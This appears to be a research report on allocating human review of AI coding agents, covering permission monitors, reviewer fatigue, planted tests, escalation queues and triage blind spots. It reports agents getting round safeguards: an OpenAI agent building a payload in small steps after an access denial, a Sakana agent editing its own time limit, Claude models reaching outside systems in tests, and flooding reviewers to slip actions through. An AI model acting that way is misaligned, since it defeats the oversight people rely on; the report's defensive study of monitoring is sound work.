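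*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of three products and counted only actions that reached a monitor.

| Product | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
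| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three monitors blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The Claude Code result is also unstable. In two repeat tests on the same 24 forbidden actions, its monitor missed ten and then 16.

But the monitors often had no way to know the rule. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only that user's files, but this limit isn't in the request. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

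The researchers then added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change. On the same recorded actions, the Claude Code monitor's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When the three agents did the tasks again with these statements, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

This suggests that a minute of human attention can be more useful before the agent starts than while it is working. A user who knows that only their own files may be deleted can say so once, rather than having to spot someone else's file in the fiftieth permission request. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues took their statements of the rules from the answer key, and real users will forget some rules. No people reviewed these actions, so we don't know whether they would have done better than the monitors.

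### Why people miss rare targets

Besides missing things because of fatigue, reviewers tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined it. When the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%.

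Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they say a target is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, showed no reliable difference from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. The experiments used visual searches, and the effect may differ for commands and code.

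An invented example shows how a stricter criterion leads to misses. Suppose a reviewer gives each action a suspicion score. Harmless actions average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer reads the 1,000 actions from the worked example, 80 of them harmful, and blocks every action that scores above a threshold.

| | Blocks above 1 | Blocks above 2 |
|---|---|---|
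| Harmful actions missed | 13 | 40 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 146 | 21 |
| Total mistakes | 159 | 61 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones in both columns. A reviewer who only tries to be right as often as possible will prefer the higher threshold and miss half the harmful actions. But if a miss does ten times as much damage as a false alarm, the lower threshold results in 276 units of damage and the higher one in 421. Reviewers therefore need to know how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as what to look for.

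The triage policy affects how rare harmful cases seem to reviewers. In the worked example, 8% of the monitor's top 1,000 actions are harmful, compared with 0.1% of a random sample. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be strongest in random audits, where each harmful case found matters most for estimating hidden harm. Mixing the audited actions unmarked into the ordinary queue might help, because reviewers would not know which cases were almost certain to be harmless.

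### Inserted test cases

Planted cases can show how much reviewers miss, and they may also make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter among similar shapes. In some blocks, they added 50 trials that always contained a target, and afterwards showed the students where it was. They measured detection only on the ordinary trials.

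Detection improved in all four experiments, rising from 68.0% to 75.6% in the third and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the fourth, while false alarms stayed rare.

The improvement was specific to the kind of target the researchers inserted. In the second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. If every inserted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that this happened because students looked first at shapes resembling the most frequently inserted target. By analogy, planting dangerous file deletions may not help reviewers notice data theft. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of it, but they didn't test this.

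Planted cases also use up review time. In three of the experiments, they made up a quarter of the trials in their block. Suppose the company in the worked example gives 250 of its 1,000 daily reviews to planted cases, and its reviewers' catch rate rises from 68% to 76%. They would stop as much harm as before only if the 250 actions they no longer review included at most about eight of the 80 harmful ones. That is possible if the company drops the lowest-ranked actions, but it leaves little room for error. Planting fewer cases would take less review time but might also help less.

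Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, made a fairer comparison by keeping the workload equal. They simulated the Australian practice in which two people read each image and a third reviews disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image at first, and the time saved went to extra images that all contained a fake target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

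In the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two experiments, students had to tell fuzzy discs, which stood for malignant tumors, from sharp-edged ones. Inserting extra targets appeared to help them find more of the real targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity was no better than with two readers, so Chen and Howe didn't recommend a clinical trial. The experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, and none of the participants were radiologists.

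The two sets of results are consistent if planted cases mainly make people more willing to report a target. Students in the 2026 experiments could easily recognize the target letter once they looked at it, so greater willingness caused few false alarms, but the fuzzy discs were easy to confuse with harmless shapes. Planted cases will therefore probably help most with commands that are obviously dangerous to anyone who reads them, and least with actions whose danger depends on an unstated rule. Extra false alarms may also be more acceptable in AI oversight than in cancer screening, because blocking a harmless command often leads only to a retry.

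Some evidence from real work comes from airport security. According to research cited by Becker and colleagues, threat detection rose at airports that projected fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, compared with airports that didn't. The screeners also found the work more engaging. Detailed performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check which kinds of planted weapon help most.

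### Feedback and a second reader

Feedback can reduce or worsen the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets in studies that gave feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. By contrast, students in the probe-trial experiments got feedback only on inserted trials, all of which contained a target.

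In the fourth of those experiments, half the students got no feedback. Inserted targets still helped them find the kind of target they had seen most often, so the benefit probably came mainly from targets seeming more common. Students who got feedback were more accurate overall. A company that plants test cases should therefore tell reviewers which ones they missed, but shouldn't keep sending them messages confirming that harmless cases were harmless.

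Kunar and colleagues tested false feedback with 60 people who looked for cancers in mammograms. One group was told that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. They then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and they got no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a second experiment, false figures about both kinds of error increased false alarms without reducing misses. It would also be hard to keep deceiving reviewers, since they would eventually discuss their feedback with each other. Honest motivation worked in one case, where people missed fewer cancers after the researchers stressed the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters but not cancers.

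The evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues count a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues as evidence against double reading, while Kunar and colleagues count the same experiment in its favor. A second reader helps less if both people miss the same targets, which is likely if both expect to find nothing. Even if their mistakes were independent, two people who each stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands would together stop about 25%, far below the monitor's 89%.

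### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

The simulation by Turan, in which asking a reviewer too often lowers the end-to-end catch rate, uses this formula for the chance that the reviewer judges a case correctly:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of cases already reviewed, C is the number a person can review before tiring, s is the reliability lost with each further review, and r_min is the lowest possible reliability. The reviewer described earlier has C = 50, s = 0.02 and r_min = 0.2, so their reliability reaches its minimum after 90 cases.

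When the guard escalates more often, it allows fewer dangerous actions without asking, but the reviewer tires and approves more of them, so the best escalation rate is between the extremes. Turan also ran the model with reviewers who tire sooner. The last row repeats the earlier result for comparison.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at that rate | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
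|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says openly that fatigue in this model is an assumption, and proposes a study with real reviewers.

The best rates of 64% to 72% also depend heavily on the test set, in which Turan had labeled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or a block. The best rate would presumably be far lower in ordinary work, where the vast majority of actions are harmless.

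The Claude Code study provides a rough check on the formula. It supports the assumption that people get worse at reviewing as requests accumulate, but contradicts the assumption that they start out perfect. Even early in a session, testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands. Reviewers like these would let through about 83% of the dangerous commands escalated to them, and more as their performance declined. Changing the escalation rate would then matter less than having the monitor block clear dangers itself.

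A second simulation covers flooding, in which an attacker hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones to tire the reviewer. It sets C to 25 and compares two policies:

- A cautious guard escalates 88% of routine actions. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has a 40% chance of approving the malicious one, and this later rises to 80%.
- A more selective guard escalates 26%. The attack always fails until there are about 100 harmless actions, but its success rate also reaches 80% by about 250.

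The selective guard therefore delays the problem but does not remove it. The comparison also somewhat favors this guard, because the simulation assumes that the malicious action reaches the reviewer, and a guard that escalates less is more likely to allow that action without review.

A language model played all three of Turan's reviewers, so their disagreement was simulated too. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority view matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. Real reviewers might agree more or less than this, so a team would need to measure its own agreement.

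### Watching people oversee agents

Some recent studies observed people checking an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed them but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

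Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one, or 39%. Rarity can't explain the misses, because a third of all tasks contained a hidden defect and another third a visible one. Without a visible failure, many people didn't run the kind of test that would have exposed the problem.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for spotting missed defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

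Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so forcing everyone to spend 11 minutes wouldn't necessarily produce the same results. Participants also had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked. The 16 who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught it. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably separate good reviews from bad ones.

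A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Detection also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants saw the results of their first three solutions. Seeing the results may have helped, but so may practice, and the two effects can't be separated because every participant saw the results.

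Better displays don't automatically produce better reviews. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the agent's standard display was a long log of steps and screenshots. On one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, the participants and the agent together got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

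The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. With 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result is a good reason for companies to judge a review tool by the errors people catch with it, because reviewers could become faster and more confident without catching more errors.

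People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a price wrong or fail to scroll down a page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a summary of the process can hide such mistakes, but that participants felt lost without any account of what the agent had done.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

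Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a deeper problem than tired reviewers and poor displays. Supervising an agent requires critical judgment, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing, and they argue that long use of AI systems weakens all three. They connect this to an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

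They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human judgments, so careless approvals could teach the next model that careless work is acceptable.

They recommend that developers build in pauses at important moments and displays that help people regain their understanding of the work. They also recommend that companies using agents rotate reviewers, train them to recognize fatigue and give them work that maintains their skills.

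The evidence is stronger for short-term lapses than for a lasting loss of ability. Testers in the Claude Code study got worse within a session, but nobody followed them for months. Much of the evidence for long-term decline comes from earlier kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. In the 36-person study, people with more experience with AI agents were not measurably better or worse at catching defects.

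The same study does support the advice to preserve skill. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. If the effect is real, a company that stops giving its reviewers programming work may slowly lose the people best able to catch an agent's mistakes.

The advice to add pauses needs qualifying, because a permission request for every command is also a pause, and people approved nearly all of those requests. Mitchell and colleagues ask for pauses at strategic points. The plan stage is a promising one, because users already reject 39% of plans and can state there what the agent may touch. A company could test whether people would also catch more of the dangerous plans at this stage by planting some.

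## How should hours be divided between labeling, monitoring and escalation?

A company should move hours between labeling, monitoring and escalation until the last hour in each job prevents about the same loss. If the last hour of monitoring prevents $200 of damage and one more hour of labeling would eventually prevent $500, moving an hour from monitoring to labeling gains $300. Each additional hour moved gains less, and eventually nothing, because reviewers give up their least suspicious alerts first and label the most useful cases first.

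The average value of an hour spent on a job is a poor guide to whether the job should get more hours. Escalation may prevent most of a company's losses, but if reviewers already answer every request within a minute, another hour of it is worth very little. Some jobs should get no hours, such as labeling for a monitor that the company will retire next week.

### When each job pays off

The three jobs are hard to compare because they prevent losses at different times.

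A label helps only after the monitor is retrained on it, so its value depends on how long the new monitor stays in use and how many cases it scores. Some labels take no extra time, since in Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation every review also produces one.

Monitoring finds harm either after it has happened or while it is under way. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call the first post-hoc auditing and the second real-time monitoring. In one of their examples, a research agent from Sakana AI tried to edit the code to extend a time limit that its experiments had exceeded. A reviewer who discovers this a day later can discard the result and fix the permissions, and one who sees it immediately can also stop the run.

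Escalation is less valuable the longer a case waits, if the harm continues in the meantime. Suppose an agent is leaking customer records at a steady rate and will finish in four hours. A reviewer who stops it after one hour saves three-quarters of the records, and one who responds after four hours saves none. If the system blocks the action until someone responds, the delay only makes the agent and the user wait.

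Passi and Singh also describe steering, which means setting an agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts. Steering takes human time too, and the permission experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that this time can be very well spent. A company that divides its hours only among labeling, monitoring and escalation may overlook steering.

### How long does labeling take to pay for itself?

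Reviewers at the company in the worked example check the 1,000 actions the monitor ranks highest each day. Suppose they stop reviewing the lowest-ranked 100 of these and use the time to label 100 other cases for training, with each label taking as long as a review. If they would have stopped two harmful actions a day among the 100 actions they no longer review, then after 30 days the company has 3,000 new labels but has let through 60 more harmful actions.

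The company then retrains the monitor and returns all 1,000 daily reviews to monitoring. If the new monitor leads to three more catches a day, the company recovers the 60 missed catches in 20 days, or 50 days after it started. After that, its lead grows by three catches a day.

Moving a second 100 reviews a day would probably be a worse deal. Those reviews come from higher in the ranking, so giving them up loses more, and the extra labels teach the monitor less. With invented figures for the second group:

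| Daily reviews moved | Catches lost in 30 days | Extra catches per day afterwards | Days to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| Second 100 | 120 | 1 | 120 |

The company should move the first 100 hours only if it expects the improvement to last more than 20 days. If it replaces its agents ten days after retraining and the improvement disappears, it will have recovered only 30 of the 60 lost catches. Moving the second 100 hours is worthwhile only if the improvement lasts four months, which is a long time for a monitor of AI agents.

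Counting catches also ignores how severe each problem is, so measuring the damage prevented would be better where the company can estimate it.

The gain of three a day is the hardest number to estimate in advance. A company could label for one week, retrain the monitor with and without the new labels, and compare the two versions on planted cases and past random audits. If they perform about the same, three more weeks of similar labels are unlikely to make up for the roughly 45 catches lost.

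### Learning where labels help most

Labeling hours also have to be divided among tasks. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a company that uses AI to estimate many averages, such as customers' average answer to each survey question. The AI predicts every customer's answers, and the company corrects the predictions using a sample of real answers. The company wants to know which questions need the most human answers.

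For each task, they define a difficulty, A, as the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. An AI that rates everything exactly ten points too high creates no difficulty, because a few labels reveal the error and the same correction works every time. Errors that vary unpredictably from case to case need many more labels.

With n labels, the expected squared error of the estimate is about A/n, so one more label reduces it by about A/n². If w is the importance of the task and c the cost of a label, the benefit per dollar is:

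w × A / (c × n²)

The next label should go to the task with the highest value. Repeating this brings the values closer together, following the same principle as dividing hours so that the last hour in each job is equally valuable. Once the values are equal, the number of labels for each task is proportional to √(w × A / c).

Suppose two equally important tasks have difficulties of 4 and 1, and each task's error is its difficulty divided by its number of labels. If each task has ten labels, one more label reduces the error by about 0.04 on the first task and 0.01 on the second. With 30 labels in total, the best division is 20 for the first task and 10 for the second, which gives a combined error of 4/20 + 1/10 = 0.30. An equal split gives 0.33 and would need about 33 labels in total to reach 0.30.

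Each task's difficulty is unknown at the start, so the method estimates it while spending the budget. In the experiments, it began with three labels per task and estimated each task's difficulty by comparing those labels with the AI's predictions. It then added an uncertainty bonus that favored tasks with few labels, as Lykouris and Weng's method does, and gave the next label to the task with the highest resulting score.

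In a simulation with 100 tasks, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, where a small language model predicted each person's answers, it saved at most 4.5% of labels. The survey left less room for improvement because an equal split's expected error was already within about 10% of the best possible, compared with about 36% in the simulation. The simulated savings also shrank when the researchers made the tasks more alike. A company should therefore expect a large saving only if its tasks differ a lot in difficulty, importance or cost.

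The method can assign too few labels to tasks with rare but serious harms. If 0.1% of cases in one task are harmful and the AI calls every case harmless, A is only about 0.001. A task with an even split of answers that the AI can't predict has an A of 0.25. With equal weights and costs, the second task would get about 16 times as many labels, even if the rare harm were catastrophic. To correct this, someone has to give the first task a high w.

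Ye and colleagues studied how to divide labels among tasks, but not how to divide hours among labeling, monitoring and escalation. To divide hours, a company would need to estimate the value of the last hour spent on each job. For monitoring, it could use the harm that reviewers find in the lowest-ranked cases they read. For labeling, it could use the retraining test described above. For escalation, it could check its logs for damage that occurred while a request was waiting for an answer. These estimates will be crude, but they should be good enough to reveal a tenfold difference between jobs.

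### OpenAI's monitoring funnel

OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use shows how few cases can reach people. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agents' sessions after they end, including their reasoning and tool use. Within 30 minutes, it assigns each session a category and a severity level, and it alerts staff to suspicious cases. That time covers only the monitor's work, so human review may finish later.

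In five months, the monitor scanned tens of millions of records of agents' work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff. Many came from OpenAI testers deliberately provoking bad behavior. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which covers cases such as an agent scheming against its developers.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. In one case, an agent hit an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including building a payload in small steps so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. After that, similar incidents became less frequent. The value of an hour of monitoring therefore includes both the harm stopped in the reviewed session and the repeat incidents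 that a fix prevents.

The funnel can't show how much misbehavior the monitor missed. Zero alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor failed to recognize scheming. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure the share of misbehavior its monitor misses in ordinary use.

OpenAI did offer two pieces of evidence. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is reassuring about conspicuous misbehavior but doesn't show whether the monitor catches what employees miss. The latest monitor also got a perfect score on a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that this test was easier than real work in several respects.

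Random audits could put an upper limit on how many cases the monitor missed, but they would take a lot of reviewer time. Suppose there were 20 million records in total, so that moderate alerts made up one in 20,000. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 60,000 random unflagged records without finding a problem to conclude, with 95% confidence, that missed cases were rarer than one in 20,000. That is 60 times as many records as the monitor sent to people in five months.

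The funnel also doesn't show whether seven alerts a day is the right number. OpenAI could test this by temporarily lowering the threshold and reading the next 500 cases. Finding serious problems there would be a reason to spend more hours on monitoring. If there were none, the hours would probably do more good elsewhere, perhaps on planted tests aimed at misbehavior that gets a low score.

### Rules for escalation

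An escalation rule should state who decides, by when, and what the system does if nobody answers. A simple version for a company's coding agents might look like this:

| Level | Example | Answer due within | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Agent wants to install an unfamiliar package | 4 hours | Agent skips the step and continues |
| Medium | Agent wants to change settings that other teams use | 30 minutes | Action stays blocked and the request goes to a second reviewer |
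| High | Agent is already copying customer files to outside storage | 5 minutes | System stops the agent and cuts off its access |

The deadline should depend on how fast the harm grows as well as how bad it could become. Deleting a production database is worse than copying a few files, but if the system holds the deletion until someone approves it, the request can safely wait overnight. The copying is more urgent because it continues during the wait.

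Allowing an action when nobody answers is a dangerous default, because actions are then approved automatically whenever the review queue is full. For most actions that haven't started, the safe default is to keep them blocked. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, so it also depends on a user being there to answer.

Stopping isn't always safe either. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable, so developers should give long tasks points at which the agent can stop without damage. A stop order also has to reach every agent that the first one started. Reid and colleagues warn that those agents can otherwise keep running with nobody in charge, and recommend automatic time limits as a backup.

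Reviewers need the power to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should be able to pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back actions. Passi and Singh, drawing partly on fieldwork in a computational biology lab, warn that people without enough authority, time or information can take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

In the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, extra reviewers waiting for alerts could have cut at most three minutes from a delay of more than two and a half hours. The company had far more to gain from shortening the rest of the delay, whatever caused it.

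### Why a busy reviewer answers late

Deadlines become hard to meet well before reviewers run out of time. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of ten cases an hour. Cases arrive at random, review times vary randomly around six minutes, and the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. In this simple queue, known as M/M/1, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision is:

1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

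| Arrivals per hour | Time reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average cases waiting or under review | Decisions that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 hours | 4 | 14% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 | 61% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 | 90% |

Going from 8 to 9.9 arrivals an hour increases the work by about a quarter and the delay 20-fold. Cases arrive in bunches, and a reviewer can't save the idle minutes of a quiet hour for a busy one. With little idle time, the next bunch arrives before the reviewer has cleared the last. At ten or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing.

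These are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue wouldn't reach a ten-hour delay in one day. Delays are also shorter when review times vary less. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average delay at 9.5 arrivals an hour would be about one hour instead of two. But a single fault in an agent can set off dozens of requests at once, which makes delays longer than the formula predicts.

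The value of extra review time therefore depends heavily on how busy the queue is. When 9.5 cases arrive an hour, handling one more case an hour cuts the average delay from two hours to 40 minutes. When eight arrive, it saves only ten minutes. Removing one unnecessary request an hour has a similar effect and may be cheaper.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. When requests exceed the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. Without such a rule, reviewers under pressure may approve faster, which shortens the queue while letting more harm through.

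Severity levels help a great deal in a busy queue. Suppose one of the 9.5 cases an hour is urgent, and the reviewer finishes the open case before taking urgent ones ahead of the rest. The average time to a decision falls from two hours to about 12 minutes for urgent cases and rises to about two hours and 13 minutes for the others. But if staff mark nine of the 9.5 cases as urgent, the average for urgent cases is over an hour.

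### Using the quiet minutes

A reviewer who handles eight escalations an hour is idle 20% of the time, or about 1.6 hours in an eight-hour day. Cutting this slack would be a mistake because escalations would then wait longer. The reviewer can use it for labeling, which can be paused whenever an escalation arrives. Switching between tasks takes some attention, so the company wouldn't get the full 1.6 hours of useful work.

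Under this arrangement, a month of constant escalations would leave no time for labeling, so the monitor wouldn't improve and the escalations would continue. Reserving a minimum number of hours for labeling every week would help the company break this cycle.

A better monitor can greatly reduce the number of flags people have to review. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. The company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). If flags in the busy queue above fell by 48%, from 9.5 an hour to about 4.9, the average time to a decision would fall from two hours to 12 minutes.

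That is the developer's estimate, and even if the new tool finds as many abusive images as the old one, both may miss others. Still, halving the flags without finding less abuse would free a lot of expert time, some of which could go to looking for the images both tools miss.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

More review hours don't help if reviewers find a dangerous case but the escalation rule doesn't let them pass it on. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that around two dozen other people were injured.

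OpenAI did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for doing so, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). The monitor had flagged the account and people had read the conversations, so if this explanation is right, neither a better monitor nor more reviewers would have changed the outcome.

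OpenAI has since changed how it handles such cases. According to O'Leary, some of the changes began months before the letter:

- The criteria for referral are more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.
- Mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

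O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would refer the account to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April for not reporting the account (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The ban also gave less protection than it seemed to, because the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. A ban closes the reviewer's case, but the person may still be dangerous and may be harder to find. For threats of violence, an escalation rule could therefore require someone to check for new accounts after a ban.

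Accounts differ on who made the decision. Bond describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this and said that public relations played no part. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province has also sued the company. The main failure was in who had the final say if the allegation is true, or in the threshold for telling the police if OpenAI's account is right. Either way, a written record of each recommendation and the reasons for the final decision would make such disputes easier to settle.

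A lower threshold also does harm. Suppose a company refers everyone whose conversations suggest at least a one in 1,000 chance of an attack. Among people at that cut-off, 999 out of 1,000 would never attack anyone, and some would face a frightening police visit because of fiction or dark thoughts they had shared with a chatbot. In NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman worries that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them. Tim Marple, who used to work on threat detection at OpenAI, wants laws that make reporting mandatory.

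One terrible case can't show where the threshold should be. The public learned about this account because its owner carried out an attack, and doesn't know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed whose owners harmed nobody. The police might not have been able to prevent the attack, though a referral would have given them eight months to try.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The report would be useful for judging the referral threshold only if it included how many flagged accounts reviewers decided not to refer and what the company later learned about those accounts.

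## Which policies leave blind spots that can be exploited?

Every triage policy leaves blind spots, but they are easiest to exploit when the policy follows a fixed rule that outsiders can learn. Random audits catch little harm, but nobody can arrange to avoid them.

### Accidental and learned blind spots

A review policy can leave a blind spot even if no one exploits it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while preparing files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models,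 and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

Nobody had steered the fourth incident into that gap. A blind spot is more dangerous when people exploit it, because they move more harm into it. In the worked example, if the people behind the 80 flagged harmful actions learned which kinds of action get low scores and switched to them, the flag rate would fall from 80% to zero without any change to the monitor. Past audits would give no warning, because a month of clean audits only lets reviewers use the rule of three to put an upper bound on how much harm was in the gap that month, not on how much people will put there once they know about it.

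An AI system can also learn to use a blind spot without intending to, because training makes behavior that scores well more common, and that can include violations its graders miss.

The table compares the blind spots of the four policies, with a final row for a weakness that any of them can have.

| Policy | Harm that gets through | What an offender needs | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Confident errors | A type of case that the model confidently misjudges | Random audits, or paying people to find such cases |
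| Risk-weighted flagging with a threshold | Harm just under the threshold | A rough idea of where the threshold is | Some review below the threshold |
| Disagreement routing | Errors shared by all the models | A weakness that all the models have | Random audits, or monitors with different information |
| Random audit | Most rare harm, because few draws hit it | Luck | More audits of riskier groups |
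| Any policy that sends people too many cases | Harm that overloaded reviewers approve | A way to lengthen the queue | Limits on each source |

Unlike the other policies, random audits don't give an offender who knows the rule a safer place to act. But an offender who needs to succeed only once is likely to get away with it. If people audit 1% of actions and recognize 60% of the harmful ones they read, a single violation has a 99.4% chance of getting through. Whether anyone attempts one then depends on the consequences of being caught.

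### The inspection game

Game theorists study this decision as the inspection game. Suppose a violation is worth g to an offender if it succeeds and costs them f if a reviewer catches it. A person reviews the case with probability a and recognizes the violation with probability d, the reviewer catch rate. The offender's average payoff is:

(1 − a × d) × g − a × d × f

This equals g − a × d × (g + f), so violation stops paying when:

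a ≥ g / (d × (g + f))

Suppose the penalty is nine times the gain, so g = 1 and f = 9. The required share of cases to review depends heavily on how good the reviewers are.

| Reviewer catch rate (d) | Share of cases people must review (a) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.136 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.05 | No share is enough |

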